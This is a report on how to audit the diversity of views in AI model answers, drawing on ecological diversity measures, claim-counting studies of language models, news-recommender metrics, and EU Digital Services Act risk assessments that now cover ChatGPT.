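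Auditors usually take the similarities from embeddings, and the resulting effective number is not a count of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. If 50 answers each contain a different idea and every pair has a similarity of 0.70, their effective number of order 2 is 1.42, while 50 identical answers would score 1.

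Many researchers, including Jiang and colleagues, average the similarity over all pairs of answers, which carries nearly the same information as Rao's quadratic entropy. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested this average and 20 other embedding-based measures. They built series of 10,000-item data sets in which only variety, balance or disparity changed, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly.

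The average did well on artificial data, but its correlation with the right order fell by roughly half on sentences from Wikipedia. The Vendi score reached 0.77 there, and Graph Entropy, which is calculated from a network that links the embeddings, reached 0.88. Su and colleagues advise researchers not to use the average.

No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so an auditor can't tell from a higher score whether an assistant has added views, evened them out or moved them further apart. The average also did better with some embedding models than with others. The test used single English sentences, so the ranking of measures may not hold for the long answers assistants give.

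Embeddings and a count of ideas can give very different measures of diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors, first plainly and then in the role of a poet known for startling imagery. The effective number of independent directions in the embeddings rose from 13.8 to 44.8. When a language model sorted the answers by core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. The sorting is imperfect, because the share of answers that the model couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40% with the more inventive prompts.

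### Why equal numbers of prompts are not a fair comparison

When there are only five views to count, 100 answers show nearly all of those an assistant tends to express. But an assistant may make thousands of distinct claims about one topic, most of them rarely, so any sample will miss some.

Sample completeness, which ecologists call coverage, is the share of a system's whole output made up of claims the auditor has already seen. If it is 90%, the next claim has a 10% chance of being new. Completeness can be high even when the auditor has found only a small share of the distinct claims. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* describes a community in which three species make up 50%, 30% and 15% of the individuals and 100 others make up 0.05% each. A sample containing only the three common species is 95% complete but includes just 3 of the 103 species.

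Auditors can estimate completeness from the sample itself. If many items have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. Let n be the number of claims collected, f₁ the number of distinct claims seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. The estimate that Wright and colleagues use is

V = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n−1)f₁ / ((n−1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Suppose assistant C can make ten claims about a topic and assistant D can make 1,000, all equally likely, with one claim in each answer. D is 100 times as diverse. An auditor who collects 105 answers from each will find all ten of C's claims and about 100 of D's, so D will look only ten times as diverse. About 95 of D's claims will have appeared once and five twice, which gives V ≈ 0.10, while the sample from C is practically complete.

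Rarefaction corrects for this by cutting the samples down to the same completeness. A single answer from C already contains a tenth of C's claims, so at 10% completeness C shows one claim and D about 100, which matches the true ratio. In their guide for ecologists, Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree recommend comparing Hill numbers at equal completeness instead of equal sampling effort.

The correction can reverse a ranking. *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) lists the beetles from two sites. The sample from regrown land contained 140 species among 976 beetles, and the one from old-growth land contained 112 species among 237. The regrown sample is 93% complete and the old-growth sample only 65%. Cutting the regrown sample to 237 beetles should leave about 70 species. Cutting it to 65% completeness leaves about 56 beetles from about 31 species. The old-growth site,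 with 112 species, is clearly richer, and matching the number of beetles understates the difference.

Gotelli and colleagues note that richness, the Hill number of order 0, is the hardest to estimate from a small sample because it depends most on rare species. Hill numbers of order 1 and above are less sensitive to species the sample has missed.

### How Wright and colleagues counted claims

Wright and colleagues applied these methods to language models in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (posted in 2025, revised in 2026). They tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI GPT families on 155 topics, ranging from democracy and nuclear weapons to the Falklands War and K-pop. The oldest model dates from November 2022 and the newest, GPT-5, from August 2025.

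Every model answered the 200 requests on each topic twice, once from memory and once with retrieval, for a total of about 1.7 million answers. All the requests were in English and used templates from an existing collection, IssueBench. For retrieval, software selected passages from the top 20 Google results on the topic and added up to 1,000 tokens of them to the request. Each request was worded differently, so the answers resemble what many users would receive rather than what one user would get by repeating a question.

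Next, Llama 3.1 70B split the answers into separate claims, reading three sentences at a time and keeping only statements about the topic. It extracted 70 million claims, about 41 per answer. The researchers tried three sets of instructions for this step. An LLM judge rated claims from the version they chose at 4.69 out of 5 for faithfulness to the text, and estimated that this version missed about one relevant claim in every four passages. Another version missed fewer but was less faithful. The judge's ratings correlated only moderately with human ones, at 0.60 for faithfulness and 0.68 for missing claims.

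The third step was to group claims with the same meaning. The researchers treated two claims as equivalent if each entailed the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" entails "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these count as two claims. A smaller language model compared each claim with the six most similar ones, since those six had included 98.4% of matches in a trial. A claim joined a group if it matched at least one member, and software later broke up groups of more than 100.

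Wright and colleagues chose entailment because embedding similarity does not distinguish agreement from contradiction. For example, the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory has an embedding similarity of 0.94 with its negation. When they grouped claims by embedding similarity alone, the judge's rating of the groups fell from 4.17 to 3.48 out of 5.

Entailment makes the opposite mistake more often. Nearly 14% of the ungrouped claims that the judge checked belonged in a group, compared with 0.4% under the embedding method. Each of these errors inflates the count of distinct claims. Microbiologists have a similar problem when DNA sequencing errors make nonexistent species appear in their data. Chiu and Chao found in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* that these false species, which appear only once, inflate diversity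 estimates. A ranking of models can still be correct if the errors affect all of them about equally, but the absolute numbers will be too high.

Finally, the researchers estimated how complete each model's sample was on each topic, cut all the samples to the lowest level of completeness among the models, and calculated Hill-Shannon diversity. The figures depend on which models were tested, because adding a model with a very incomplete sample would have lowered the figures for all the others.

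### What they found

Diversity rose over time in every family except Qwen. The largest jumps from one generation to the next came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, whose effective number of claims was more than five times that of GPT-4o. This is evidence against the idea that models must become less diverse with each release, at least up to August 2025.

Wright and colleagues put their baseline, the top 40 Google results for each topic, through the same steps. Search averaged an effective 3,110 claims per topic, and GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621. Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 15.7% less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, confuses these percentages and says that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information.

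Most models were much further behind. A statistical model of the results estimated about 940 claims for the average system working from memory and 1,600 with retrieval. The estimate for search is imprecise, so its advantage over the average system working from memory could be anywhere from roughly 990 to 3,350 claims.

Retrieval raised diversity by about 70% on average. General topics and those tied to the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than the rest. The gain for a country's topics correlated at 0.73 with the diversity of the search results about them, so retrieval seems to help most when the web pages it draws on are already varied.

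Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. When answering from memory, small models averaged about 1,130 distinct claims, medium-sized ones about 910 and large ones about 720. The researchers suggest that large models memorise more, and so repeat the same material however a user words the request.

Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with English and local-language Wikipedia for eight countries, using only answers the models gave from memory. They used GPT-5 to split the articles into claims and match them to the models' claims. The diversity of the matching claims was significantly higher for English Wikipedia in five of the eight countries, and was not significantly higher for the local-language version in any.

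Part of this gap may come from the method. The measure doesn't adjust for article length, and a longer English article offers more claims to match. Matching claims across languages is also probably more error-prone than matching them within one. All the requests were in English, so the result describes what an English-speaking user gets when asking about another country, but not what a user who writes in Korean or Portuguese would receive.

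### How far the comparison with search holds

Forty web pages usually have dozens of authors, each with their own sources, purposes and mistakes, while GPT-5's 200 answers all come from one model. A shelf of history books would probably also score higher on this measure than any single historian. The comparison is most relevant to a whole population, because the range of claims in circulation could shrink if people who used to open different pages all start to ask the same model. It is less informative about one person, who might otherwise have read two or three pages. The pooled answers of several models would be a closer match to forty authors, but the published figures are for one model at a time.

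Other choices worked in the models' favour. The models received 200 wordings of each request, while Google received only the topic, such as "democracy". More varied search terms would probably have found more varied pages. The search samples were also much less complete than the models'. The researchers cut down a search sample only if it was more complete than the least complete model's sample. Since an incomplete sample misses rare claims, the true diversity of search is probably higher than 3,110.

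The search results also depend on place and date. Wright and colleagues ran the search on January 1, 2026, with the region set to the United States, and someone in Addis Ababa would have seen different pages. The date gives search an advantage on living politicians, such as Argentina's president Javier Milei, because web pages can include events that happened after a model's training data ended.

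The most serious gap is that nobody checked whether the claims were true. An assistant that gives ten different wrong dates for a battle therefore scores as more diverse than one that gives the right date 200 times. This could be another reason the small models led, since they tend to have less factual knowledge and may make up more claims, as a small Qwen model did in Kirsten and colleagues' tests. Models answering from memory were also more diverse on Ethiopian, Saudi and Brazilian topics than on most others, which could reflect either richer knowledge or more guessing. Web pages contain errors too, so the comparison with search could be biased in favour of either the models or search.

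Counting distinct claims also doesn't measure how many viewpoints a text includes. An essay on nuclear weapons could contain hundreds of separate facts about warheads, treaties and test sites, all chosen to support deterrence. Adding the case for disarmament might take only a few more claims, which would hardly change the total. An auditor interested in minority views has to examine which claims appear, not just how many. It is unclear whether search results are the right standard, since a search engine also makes choices when it ranks pages.

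### The same answers under another measure

Jiang and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Artificial Hivemind*. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs drawn from 25 models. Two Qwen models returned the same sentence word for word when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

For each request, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If each model had a distinctive way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, a random 50 would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but this isn't conclusive, because nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 varied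 writers answering the same request.

When Wright and colleagues applied Jiang and colleagues' measure, with a different embedding model, to the answers they had collected, most of their findings disappeared. Apart from Gemma 1 and GPT-5, the models showed little change over time, and neither size nor retrieval made a visible difference. Search results remained more diverse than the models' answers. Because the answers were the same, the change in findings came only from the measure. Part of the disagreement over whether models produce only a narrow range of answers is therefore about what to count.

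The studies also differ in design. Jiang and colleagues repeated each request in the same words, and most of their requests called for creative writing or ideas. Wright and colleagues asked for information and changed the wording every time, which can itself make the answers more varied. Wright and colleagues also scored each model separately, so their results don't rule out that models have become more varied individually while all drawing on the same pool of claims.

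Both sets of answers have a small common core and a long tail of rare items. When Wright and colleagues pooled all the models' claims about democracy, free speech, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, the fifth most common claim on each topic was about half as frequent as the first. Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled 2,150 of the metaphors for time that Jiang and colleagues had collected. They found 144 different comparisons, but a river appeared in 90.2% of the metaphors and the next most common, a thief, in 4.5%. Average similarity mainly reflects the core, while an effective number in the thousands depends heavily on the tail. A model can therefore have a high effective number even if most users who ask a single question see little beyond the core.

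## Diversity measures taken from news recommenders

Researchers who study news recommenders have developed measures that, unlike richness, entropy and the Hill numbers, can show whether an assistant's answers give each view the share it has in a population. They study exposure diversity, which is the diversity of what a system shows its users, as distinct from what is available. A news site may publish articles from every political side but show each reader articles from only one side.

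### Why general measures were not enough

Recommender researchers usually measure diversity by intra-list distance, the average distance between every pair of items in a list. If distance is 1 minus similarity, this is simply 1 minus the average similarity that Jiang and colleagues calculated for assistants' answers. Another common measure, the Gini coefficient, shows how unequally items spread over n categories:

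G = Σ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / (n − 1), added up over every pair of categories

It is 0 when all categories have equal shares and 1 when one category has everything. In the voting-age example, assistant A scores 0.79 and assistant B 0.55.

Suppose that, in a survey, the public divides 40/25/20/10/5 over the same five views. An assistant that reproduced these shares would have a Gini coefficient of 0.43 and would score worse than one that gave each view a fifth of its answers. Using the Gini coefficient therefore means choosing equal shares as the goal, which may be right. Intra-list distance doesn't specify in what respect the items should differ. Articles about football, tax, gardening and the weather are far apart in topic but may contain no disagreement.

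In *RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) compared the vocabulary of recommended articles to calculate intra-list distance. Two articles rarely share many words, and four neural recommenders tested on data from Microsoft's news site all scored between 0.98 and 0.99, so the measure barely separated them.

Much of the trouble came from that choice of distance. In *D-RDW*, Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025) based distance on the political parties each article mentioned, using data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. Three neural recommenders had an intra-list distance of 0.33 to 0.34, while lists built to balance the parties scored 0.79. The Gini coefficient also differed, at 0.87 to 0.88 for the recommenders and 0.25 for the balanced lists. General measures can therefore be informative if someone has chosen a politically relevant feature and decided what a good result would be.

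People who build recommenders disagree about what diversity means. For *Diversity of What?* (2024), Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues interviewed 12 staff at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, and asked them to pick a diverse set of five items from 15 while thinking aloud. Their ideas of diversity varied so much that the researchers think a standard definition is unlikely. The study also cites an older distinction in media research between reflection, where content follows the proportions in society, and openness, where all people and ideas get equal attention. A list can satisfy both only if society is evenly divided.

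### Five measures and four models of democracy

Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, proposed five measures that start from what news is supposed to do in a democracy:

- Calibration compares the recommendations with the user's reading history, by topic or by how difficult the articles are.
- Fragmentation compares the news events that different users see.
- Activation compares the emotional intensity of the recommended articles with that of all the articles available, on the theory that emotion moves people to act.
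- Representation compares the political views in the recommendations with a target distribution.
- Alternative voices compares how often the recommendations mention people from minority and majority groups, relative to the articles available. If minorities make up 10% of the people mentioned in the available articles but 5% of those in the recommendations, the original formula gives (5/10) / (95/90), or 0.47.

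Representation concerns what people say, and alternative voices concerns who says it.

Whether a high value is good depends on the model of democracy. The researchers used four models described by Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam. In the table, "high" means far from the comparison distribution.

| Model | What news should do | Calibration (topic) | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative voices |
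|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Serve each person's own interests | Low | High | – | – | – |
| Participatory | Equip people to act as citizens | High | Low | Medium | In proportion to society | Medium |
| Deliberative | Set out competing views calmly | – | Low | Low | Equal | – |
| Critical | Give unheard groups a platform | – | – | High | Inverse | High |

Low calibration here means close personalisation, but the 2020 paper's table uses "high" for the same thing, which makes it easy to misread. Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't consider any of the models inherently better and leave the choice to each news organisation.

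The choice of recommender greatly affects how much space a small minority's view gets. In the voting-age survey, 5% want to raise the age to 21. A participatory recommender would give that view 5% of the space, a deliberative one would give it 20%, and a critical one would give it more than any other view.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The original formulas had different ranges. Activation ran from −1 to 1, while calibration had no upper limit. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) restated all five as divergences, which measure how far one distribution, Q, is from another, P. Q describes what the recommender showed. P describes the user's history for calibration, another user's list for fragmentation, and the pool of available articles for the other three.

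A standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

This becomes infinite if Q lacks anything that P contains, so researchers mix a little of P into Q before calculating it. It also changes if P and Q swap places. RADio therefore prefers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x) / M(x))

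The result is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that don't overlap. The next table gives the result for each of the two assistants, with the survey as P.

| View | Survey | A | B | Bits added, A | Bits added, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it at 18 | 40% | 70% | 40% | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| 16 for all elections | 25% | 20% | 30% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 16 for local elections only | 20% | 8% | 30% | 0.019 | 0.007 |
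| 16 for income-tax payers | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Raise it to 21 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Total | | | | 0.097 | 0.084 |

B is closer to the population's mix of views, although it omits the two smallest. RADio reports the square root of the divergence, which is a distance metric, giving 0.31 for A and 0.29 for B. If the target is equal shares for all five views, the divergences rise to 0.287 bits for A and 0.239 bits for B, so B is still closer.

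A missing view adds half its population share to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so leaving out a view that 2% of people hold adds only 0.01 bits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence increases much more when a view is missing. With 1% of the survey distribution mixed into each assistant's, it is 0.58 for A and 0.82 for B, which reverses the ranking. On the Microsoft data, the two divergences put six recommenders in nearly the same order, according to tables in Vrijenhoek and colleagues (2024). An auditor concerned mainly with small minorities can't rely on this agreement and should report viewpoint coverage alongside either divergence.

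Both divergences treat categories as unrelated. They count lowering the voting age for all elections as equally different from lowering it only for local elections and from raising it to 21. The 2022 paper gives the example of two left-wing parties, which may be much more like each other than like a party on the extreme right.

Chance alone also produces divergence. If an assistant drew every answer at random from the survey distribution, ten answers would diverge from the survey by about 0.09 bits on average, more than B's score, while a hundred would diverge by less than 0.01. Recommendation lists are short enough for chance to matter. In the Danish study by Li and colleagues, lists of 20 articles picked at random scored 0.37 on representation, even though they were drawn from the pool they were compared with. The three neural recommenders scored 0.36 to 0.37. Without the random lists,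 a reader might have concluded from those scores that the recommenders skewed political coverage.

### Allowing for position

Readers are more likely to notice the first item in a list than the tenth. RADio therefore gives the item at rank r a weight of 1/r. The share of a view x becomes

Q*(x) = (sum of 1/r over the items that express x) / (sum of 1/r over all items)

In a list of five, the first item counts for about 44% and the last for 9%.

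Now suppose an assistant gives one paragraph to each of the five views on the voting age. Without the discount, each view counts for a fifth of the answer, and the divergence from the survey is 0.074 bits in any order. With the discount, the same five paragraphs can have a divergence of 0.008 bits if the most popular view comes first and 0.246 bits if the least popular one does.

Such a steep discount may not suit assistants. Vrijenhoek and colleagues chose it because readers of a news site look at a small part of a large collection. They mention a gentler alternative, 1/log₂(r + 1), which other researchers consider better for searches, where people want something specific and read further down. Under that formula, the first of five items counts for 34% and the last for 13%. People who ask an assistant a question probably behave more like searchers, but the right weights depend on how they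 read the answers, which can't be worked out from a formula designed for ranked lists.

### What recent recommender studies found

Results from these measures depend on how well software labels articles. To measure alternative voices, the 2022 paper counted people as minority voices if the software recognised their names but couldn't link them to a Wikipedia page. This method would count an unknown shopkeeper from the majority but miss a well-known politician from a minority. The researchers later called it "largely oversimplified". We can therefore learn little about minorities from the low scores, which were around 0.04 for the neural recommenders.

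Studies from 2025 onwards mostly tried to change what recommenders show, and used the measures to check whether they had succeeded. To serve the deliberative model, Li and colleagues built lists to match a target in which governing parties, opposition parties, both together, and independent or foreign parties each had 15% of the articles, and the remaining 40% mentioned no party. The lists scored 0.56 on representation, compared with 0.37 for random lists. The researchers counted this high divergence as success because about 79% of the articles in the pool named no party and fewer than 1% named only the opposition.

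A list could have diverged just as far from that pool by covering nothing but the government. The score measures how far the lists moved from the pool, but the party shares or their Gini coefficient are needed to show that they moved towards balance. The 2020 version of the measure avoided this problem for the deliberative model by replacing the pool with equal shares and treating a divergence close to zero as the goal.

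In *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) varied the frame of the articles, the angle from which a story is told, such as economics, morality or crime. On Brazilian news, the strongest diversification raised the divergence between the frames users saw and those in their reading history from 0.69 to 0.78. It also lowered the chance that the recommender ranked an article the user had clicked above one they hadn't, from 78% to 67%.

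On Danish news, representation hardly changed under the strongest diversification (0.71 before and after). It was highest, at 0.74, when the recommender instead favoured frames that users already knew. In that setting, more divergence from the pool went with more personalisation. The frame labels were also unreliable, since the classifier had correctly labelled only 53% of a separate set of Portuguese articles.

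In *Democratizing News Recommenders*, Hardy, Padó and colleagues (2026) turned the four models of democracy into numerical targets, with 0 for "low", 0.5 for "medium" and 1 for "high", and scored each system by its average closeness to them. Changing the settings of their own system could shift it towards different models, which was its main purpose. But a simple method that finds articles similar to the average of what the user has already read scored highest on the critical model, at 0.570. The researchers suggest that such averages are generic enough to challenge any single article's narrative. It seems at least as likely that high divergence is a poor measure of whether unheard groups get a platform. A list devoted to any single view that is rare in the pool would come close to the representation target of 1.

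*Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the five democratic measures with five traditional ones in an open toolkit. Editors can use it to set their own targets, for example that two parties should receive 50 mentions each.

### Applying the measures to assistants

These studies scored lists of existing articles. To score an assistant, an auditor needs a substitute for each part of the calculation.

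| Part | News recommender | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A ranked list of articles | The views in one answer or in many, or the pages it cites |
| What was available | The articles the site could have shown | No full equivalent; for web search, the pages it fetched |
| The user's history | Articles read | Earlier conversations and saved preferences |
| Other users | Their lists | Their answers to the same question |
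| Position | Rank in the list | Order, length and prominence within the answer, or order of citations |

Fragmentation is the easiest measure to apply to assistants. An auditor can put one question to an assistant from many accounts and compare the views in the answers, but the result is hard to interpret. The measure was developed out of fear that readers would end up in separate bubbles, so the participatory and deliberative models call for low values. An assistant that gives everybody the same narrow answer would meet that standard because it has no fragmentation.

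A low calibration value could mean that an assistant matches its explanations to what a user can follow, or that it changes its political answers to suit the user. Auditors should therefore measure difficulty and viewpoint separately, much as the recommender researchers separate difficulty and topic.

An auditor can measure activation with the same tone-scoring software, but needs reference texts in place of the article pool. An assistant that describes every dispute in the same calm tone would suit the deliberative model but not the critical one.

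The alternative voices metric is harder to apply. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warned in 2020 that counting mentions does not show whether an article quotes members of a minority group or describes them from someone else's perspective, perhaps unfavourably. An assistant can also write "some people argue" without naming anyone, so an auditor has no mentions to count.

Citations partly solve this problem because cited pages have authors and publishers. They are also the closest thing an assistant has to a recommendation list. An auditor who can see which pages an assistant fetched and which of them it cited can compare the two distributions, giving later citations less weight, as RADio does with lower-ranked recommendations. This would measure only the choice of sources, and an answer may cite five pages but take all its arguments from one. The comparison would also miss how the search engine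 narrowed the pool before the assistant saw it.

Representation is the most important of these measures for minority views, but the lack of a fixed pool also weakens it most. An auditor of a news site can check the archive to see whether the newsroom never published a view or the recommender passed it over. An assistant has no such archive, so a missing view produces the same divergence whether the model never learned it, training made it rare, or a filter blocked it.

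Vrijenhoek and colleagues noted in 2024 that their measures can't detect a skewed pool, and suggested comparing recommendations with something external, such as other publishers' output or the parties' shares in government. An external comparison is the natural starting point for an assistant that answers from memory. But it can't detect a view that is missing from both the survey and the answers, because such a view adds nothing to the divergence.

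An auditor must also choose whether to score answers separately or together. Suppose an assistant gives one of five views per answer, and the views appear across its answers in the survey's proportions. Thousands of these answers scored together show almost no divergence from the survey, but scored separately they diverge by 0.54 bits on average, because each omits four views. An assistant that lists all five views in every answer, most popular first, scores 0.008 per answer with RADio's discount. Pooled scoring therefore rewards what Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism, while separate scoring favours answers that cover every view.

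In their 2020 paper, Vrijenhoek and colleagues wrote that a single recommendation list need not cover the full spectrum of views as long as all the lists together do. Their formula is inconsistent with this because it scores each user's list separately and averages the results. A recommender whose lists together covered every view would still score badly if each reader saw only one.

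## Risk assessment and audits under European platform law

A company is usually free to ignore a finding that its assistant leaves out minority views, but the largest services in the European Union have less freedom to do so. The *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, obliges very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks that their services create for society. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in this group. The DSA doesn't require diverse answers as such, so anyone using it to challenge narrow answers has to show that they harm something the law protects.

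### The main duties

The strictest duties apply to services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. In the text of the law from the Council of the European Union, four articles matter most for an audit of answers:

- Article 34 requires the company to assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The company must consider how severe and how probable each risk is, and how its algorithms, content moderation, terms of use, advertising and data practices affect it.
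- Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, such as redesigning a feature or testing and adjusting an algorithm. The company must also consider how each measure affects fundamental rights.
- Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an outside firm, at the company's expense. The firm may not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee may not depend on the result. It gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the company has one month to adopt the firm's recommendations or explain why it won't.
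- Article 40 gives regulators access to internal data, and gives the same to researchers whom a national regulator has vetted. These researchers must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the matter, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A separate rule lets other researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, collect data that anyone can already see in the service's interface.

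The public sees a company's risk assessment well after the company completes it. Article 42 requires the company to publish the assessment within three months of receiving the audit report. OpenAI must complete its first assessment by January 2027. If the audit then takes a full year, the public may not see that assessment until spring 2028, when the models it describes could be no longer in use.

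Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, counts about €870 million in fines so far. AliExpress and Temu were fined for failing to stop illegal goods, and X for faults in moderation and transparency. No company has yet paid a fine for narrow coverage of views, cultures or languages.

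### Whether the law protects diversity

Article 34(1)(b) requires companies to assess negative effects on fundamental rights, and lists seven articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. These include Article 11, on freedom of expression and information, which covers media pluralism, and Article 21, on non-discrimination. The list omits Article 22, on cultural, religious and linguistic diversity. That article is at most implied, because the words "in particular" before the list leave room for other rights.

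Article 22 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights would be a weak basis for a complaint. The 2012 text says only that "The Union shall respect cultural, religious and linguistic diversity", which places a duty on the Union and not on companies. In a commentary on the article, Jerónimo finds it unclear whether it protects only the differences between member states or also minorities within them. If it covers only differences between states, it could support a complaint that an assistant favours English over French, but not a complaint that it favours French over Breton. Eurac Research's *The 22nd of all EU-r rights* notes that some lawyers read the article as protecting minorities, although it requires only "respect".

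Other provisions are more useful to an auditor. Article 21 of the Charter forbids discrimination on grounds that include language, religion, political opinion and membership of a national minority. It probably offers the best legal argument if speakers of a minority language get worse answers than their neighbours. Article 34(2) of the DSA also requires companies to take account of regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state. An assistant that left out a party's position before an election might come under Article 34(1)(c), which covers civic discourse and electoral processes.

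Media pluralism is a narrower idea than diversity of views. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that because the law names media pluralism, OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. But an answer can cite ten newspapers that all express the same view, or present five positions fairly without citing any newspaper. A company could therefore do well on media pluralism while its answers omitted most minority views.

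The law also requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official language of the member states. Haj Taleb points out that this leaves out widely used languages that have no official status. The rule as worded covers only platforms, so OpenAI wouldn't have to publish these figures for ChatGPT.

### What the designation of ChatGPT covers

The European Commission's press release *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It qualifies as a search engine because it responds to people's prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". OpenAI did not contest this description, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. The additional duties begin in January 2027, four months after the Commission notified the company.

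The decision was based on OpenAI's own count of people who use ChatGPT's search function. Search Engine Journal reports an average of about 159.1 million a month in the EU over the six months to March 2026. That is three and a half times the threshold, and about a third more than the 120.4 million OpenAI reported for the previous six months.

Many ChatGPT answers involve no search, and lawyers disagree about whether the duties extend to them. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) takes the narrow view that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves pages but not the conversational part.

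Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue for a broad reading of the DSA's definition of a search engine, which covers services that let people search "in principle, all websites" and return results in any format. They say a model trained on much of the web meets the same need as a search engine when it answers from memory, so the law should treat it the same way. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) also favours defining search engines by their function. The difficulty with this reading is that a model answering from memory doesn't search any websites. Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge a related problem in the rule for counting a search engine's users, which refers to information that the service has indexed.

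Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest an argument that doesn't depend on the definition of a search engine. Article 34 covers a designated service and its "related systems", which could include the chat function. The Commission's press release also mentions powers over "any related system", but only "where applicable". However, the Commission earlier designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which counts against this reading.

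The narrow reading, which covers only answers that draw on a web search, could leave about half of ChatGPT's answers outside the law, since Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches the web for 46% of queries. The excluded answers may well be less varied than the rest, because retrieval widened the range of claims on average in tests by Wright and colleagues. ChatGPT also determines automatically when to search, so the law might cover only one of the answers that two people get to the same question. The broad reading seems more workable for that reason, but the Commission hasn't settled the matter. Until it does, auditors should record whether each answer involved a search.

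### Turning a broad risk into a test

Testing for "negative effects on fundamental rights" requires first deciding whose rights and which effects to examine. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) proposed a method for doing this in four steps: plan, define scenarios, measure and evaluate. They wrote soon after the DSA came into force, when it had no guidelines on how to audit a recommender, and worried that companies would use weak audits to make existing practices look legitimate.

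In the planning step, the auditor studies the company's aims, its audience and its separate products. YouTube has at least six features that recommend videos, and each may behave differently. The auditor also brings in people who know the problem, including members of affected groups, civil society organisations and researchers. Company staff can explain how the system works, but an outside auditor has to weigh their help against the loss of independence.

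A scenario then describes one possible harm in five parts. Meßmer and Degeling's main example concerns TikTok:

| Part | Question | TikTok example |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party | Who might suffer harm? | An individual user |
| Characteristics | What is relevant about them? | In their early twenties and in a personal crisis |
| Harm | What happens to them? | They see an excessive number of videos about self-harm |
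| Platform involvement | Which part of the service contributes? | The recommender behind the "For You" feed |
| Macro impact | What is the wider effect? | A worsening mental health crisis among young adults |

One systemic risk can produce dozens of scenarios, so the auditor has to choose among them. Meßmer and Degeling sort scenarios into high and normal priority according to how many people the harm affects, whether anyone can reverse or remedy it, and what the company already does about it. They don't multiply probability by severity, as many risk assessments do, because they think putting a number on a harm such as lost self-esteem would be too subjective and close to cynical.

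The auditor chooses measurements by asking how much of the scenario each one could detect and how difficult it would be. In the TikTok case, collecting videos from the site would show how much self-harm content exists, but not whether the feed promotes it to vulnerable people. Programmed accounts that posed as users aged 18 to 25 and watched for an hour a day would show how fast the feed adapts, but little about anyone's distress. A survey of 1,000 users would record their experiences but not establish what caused them. Meßmer and Degeling think collecting videos and surveying users might together be enough.

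In the last step, the auditor compares the results with the scenario and writes a report detailed enough for others to repeat the work. Repeating a test after the company has made changes can give misleading results. If the auditor counted certain hashtags, the company can ban them, and the count will fall even if users switch to new ones. The makers of an assistant could similarly improve its results by training it on the auditor's published questions, so the auditor should keep some questions secret.

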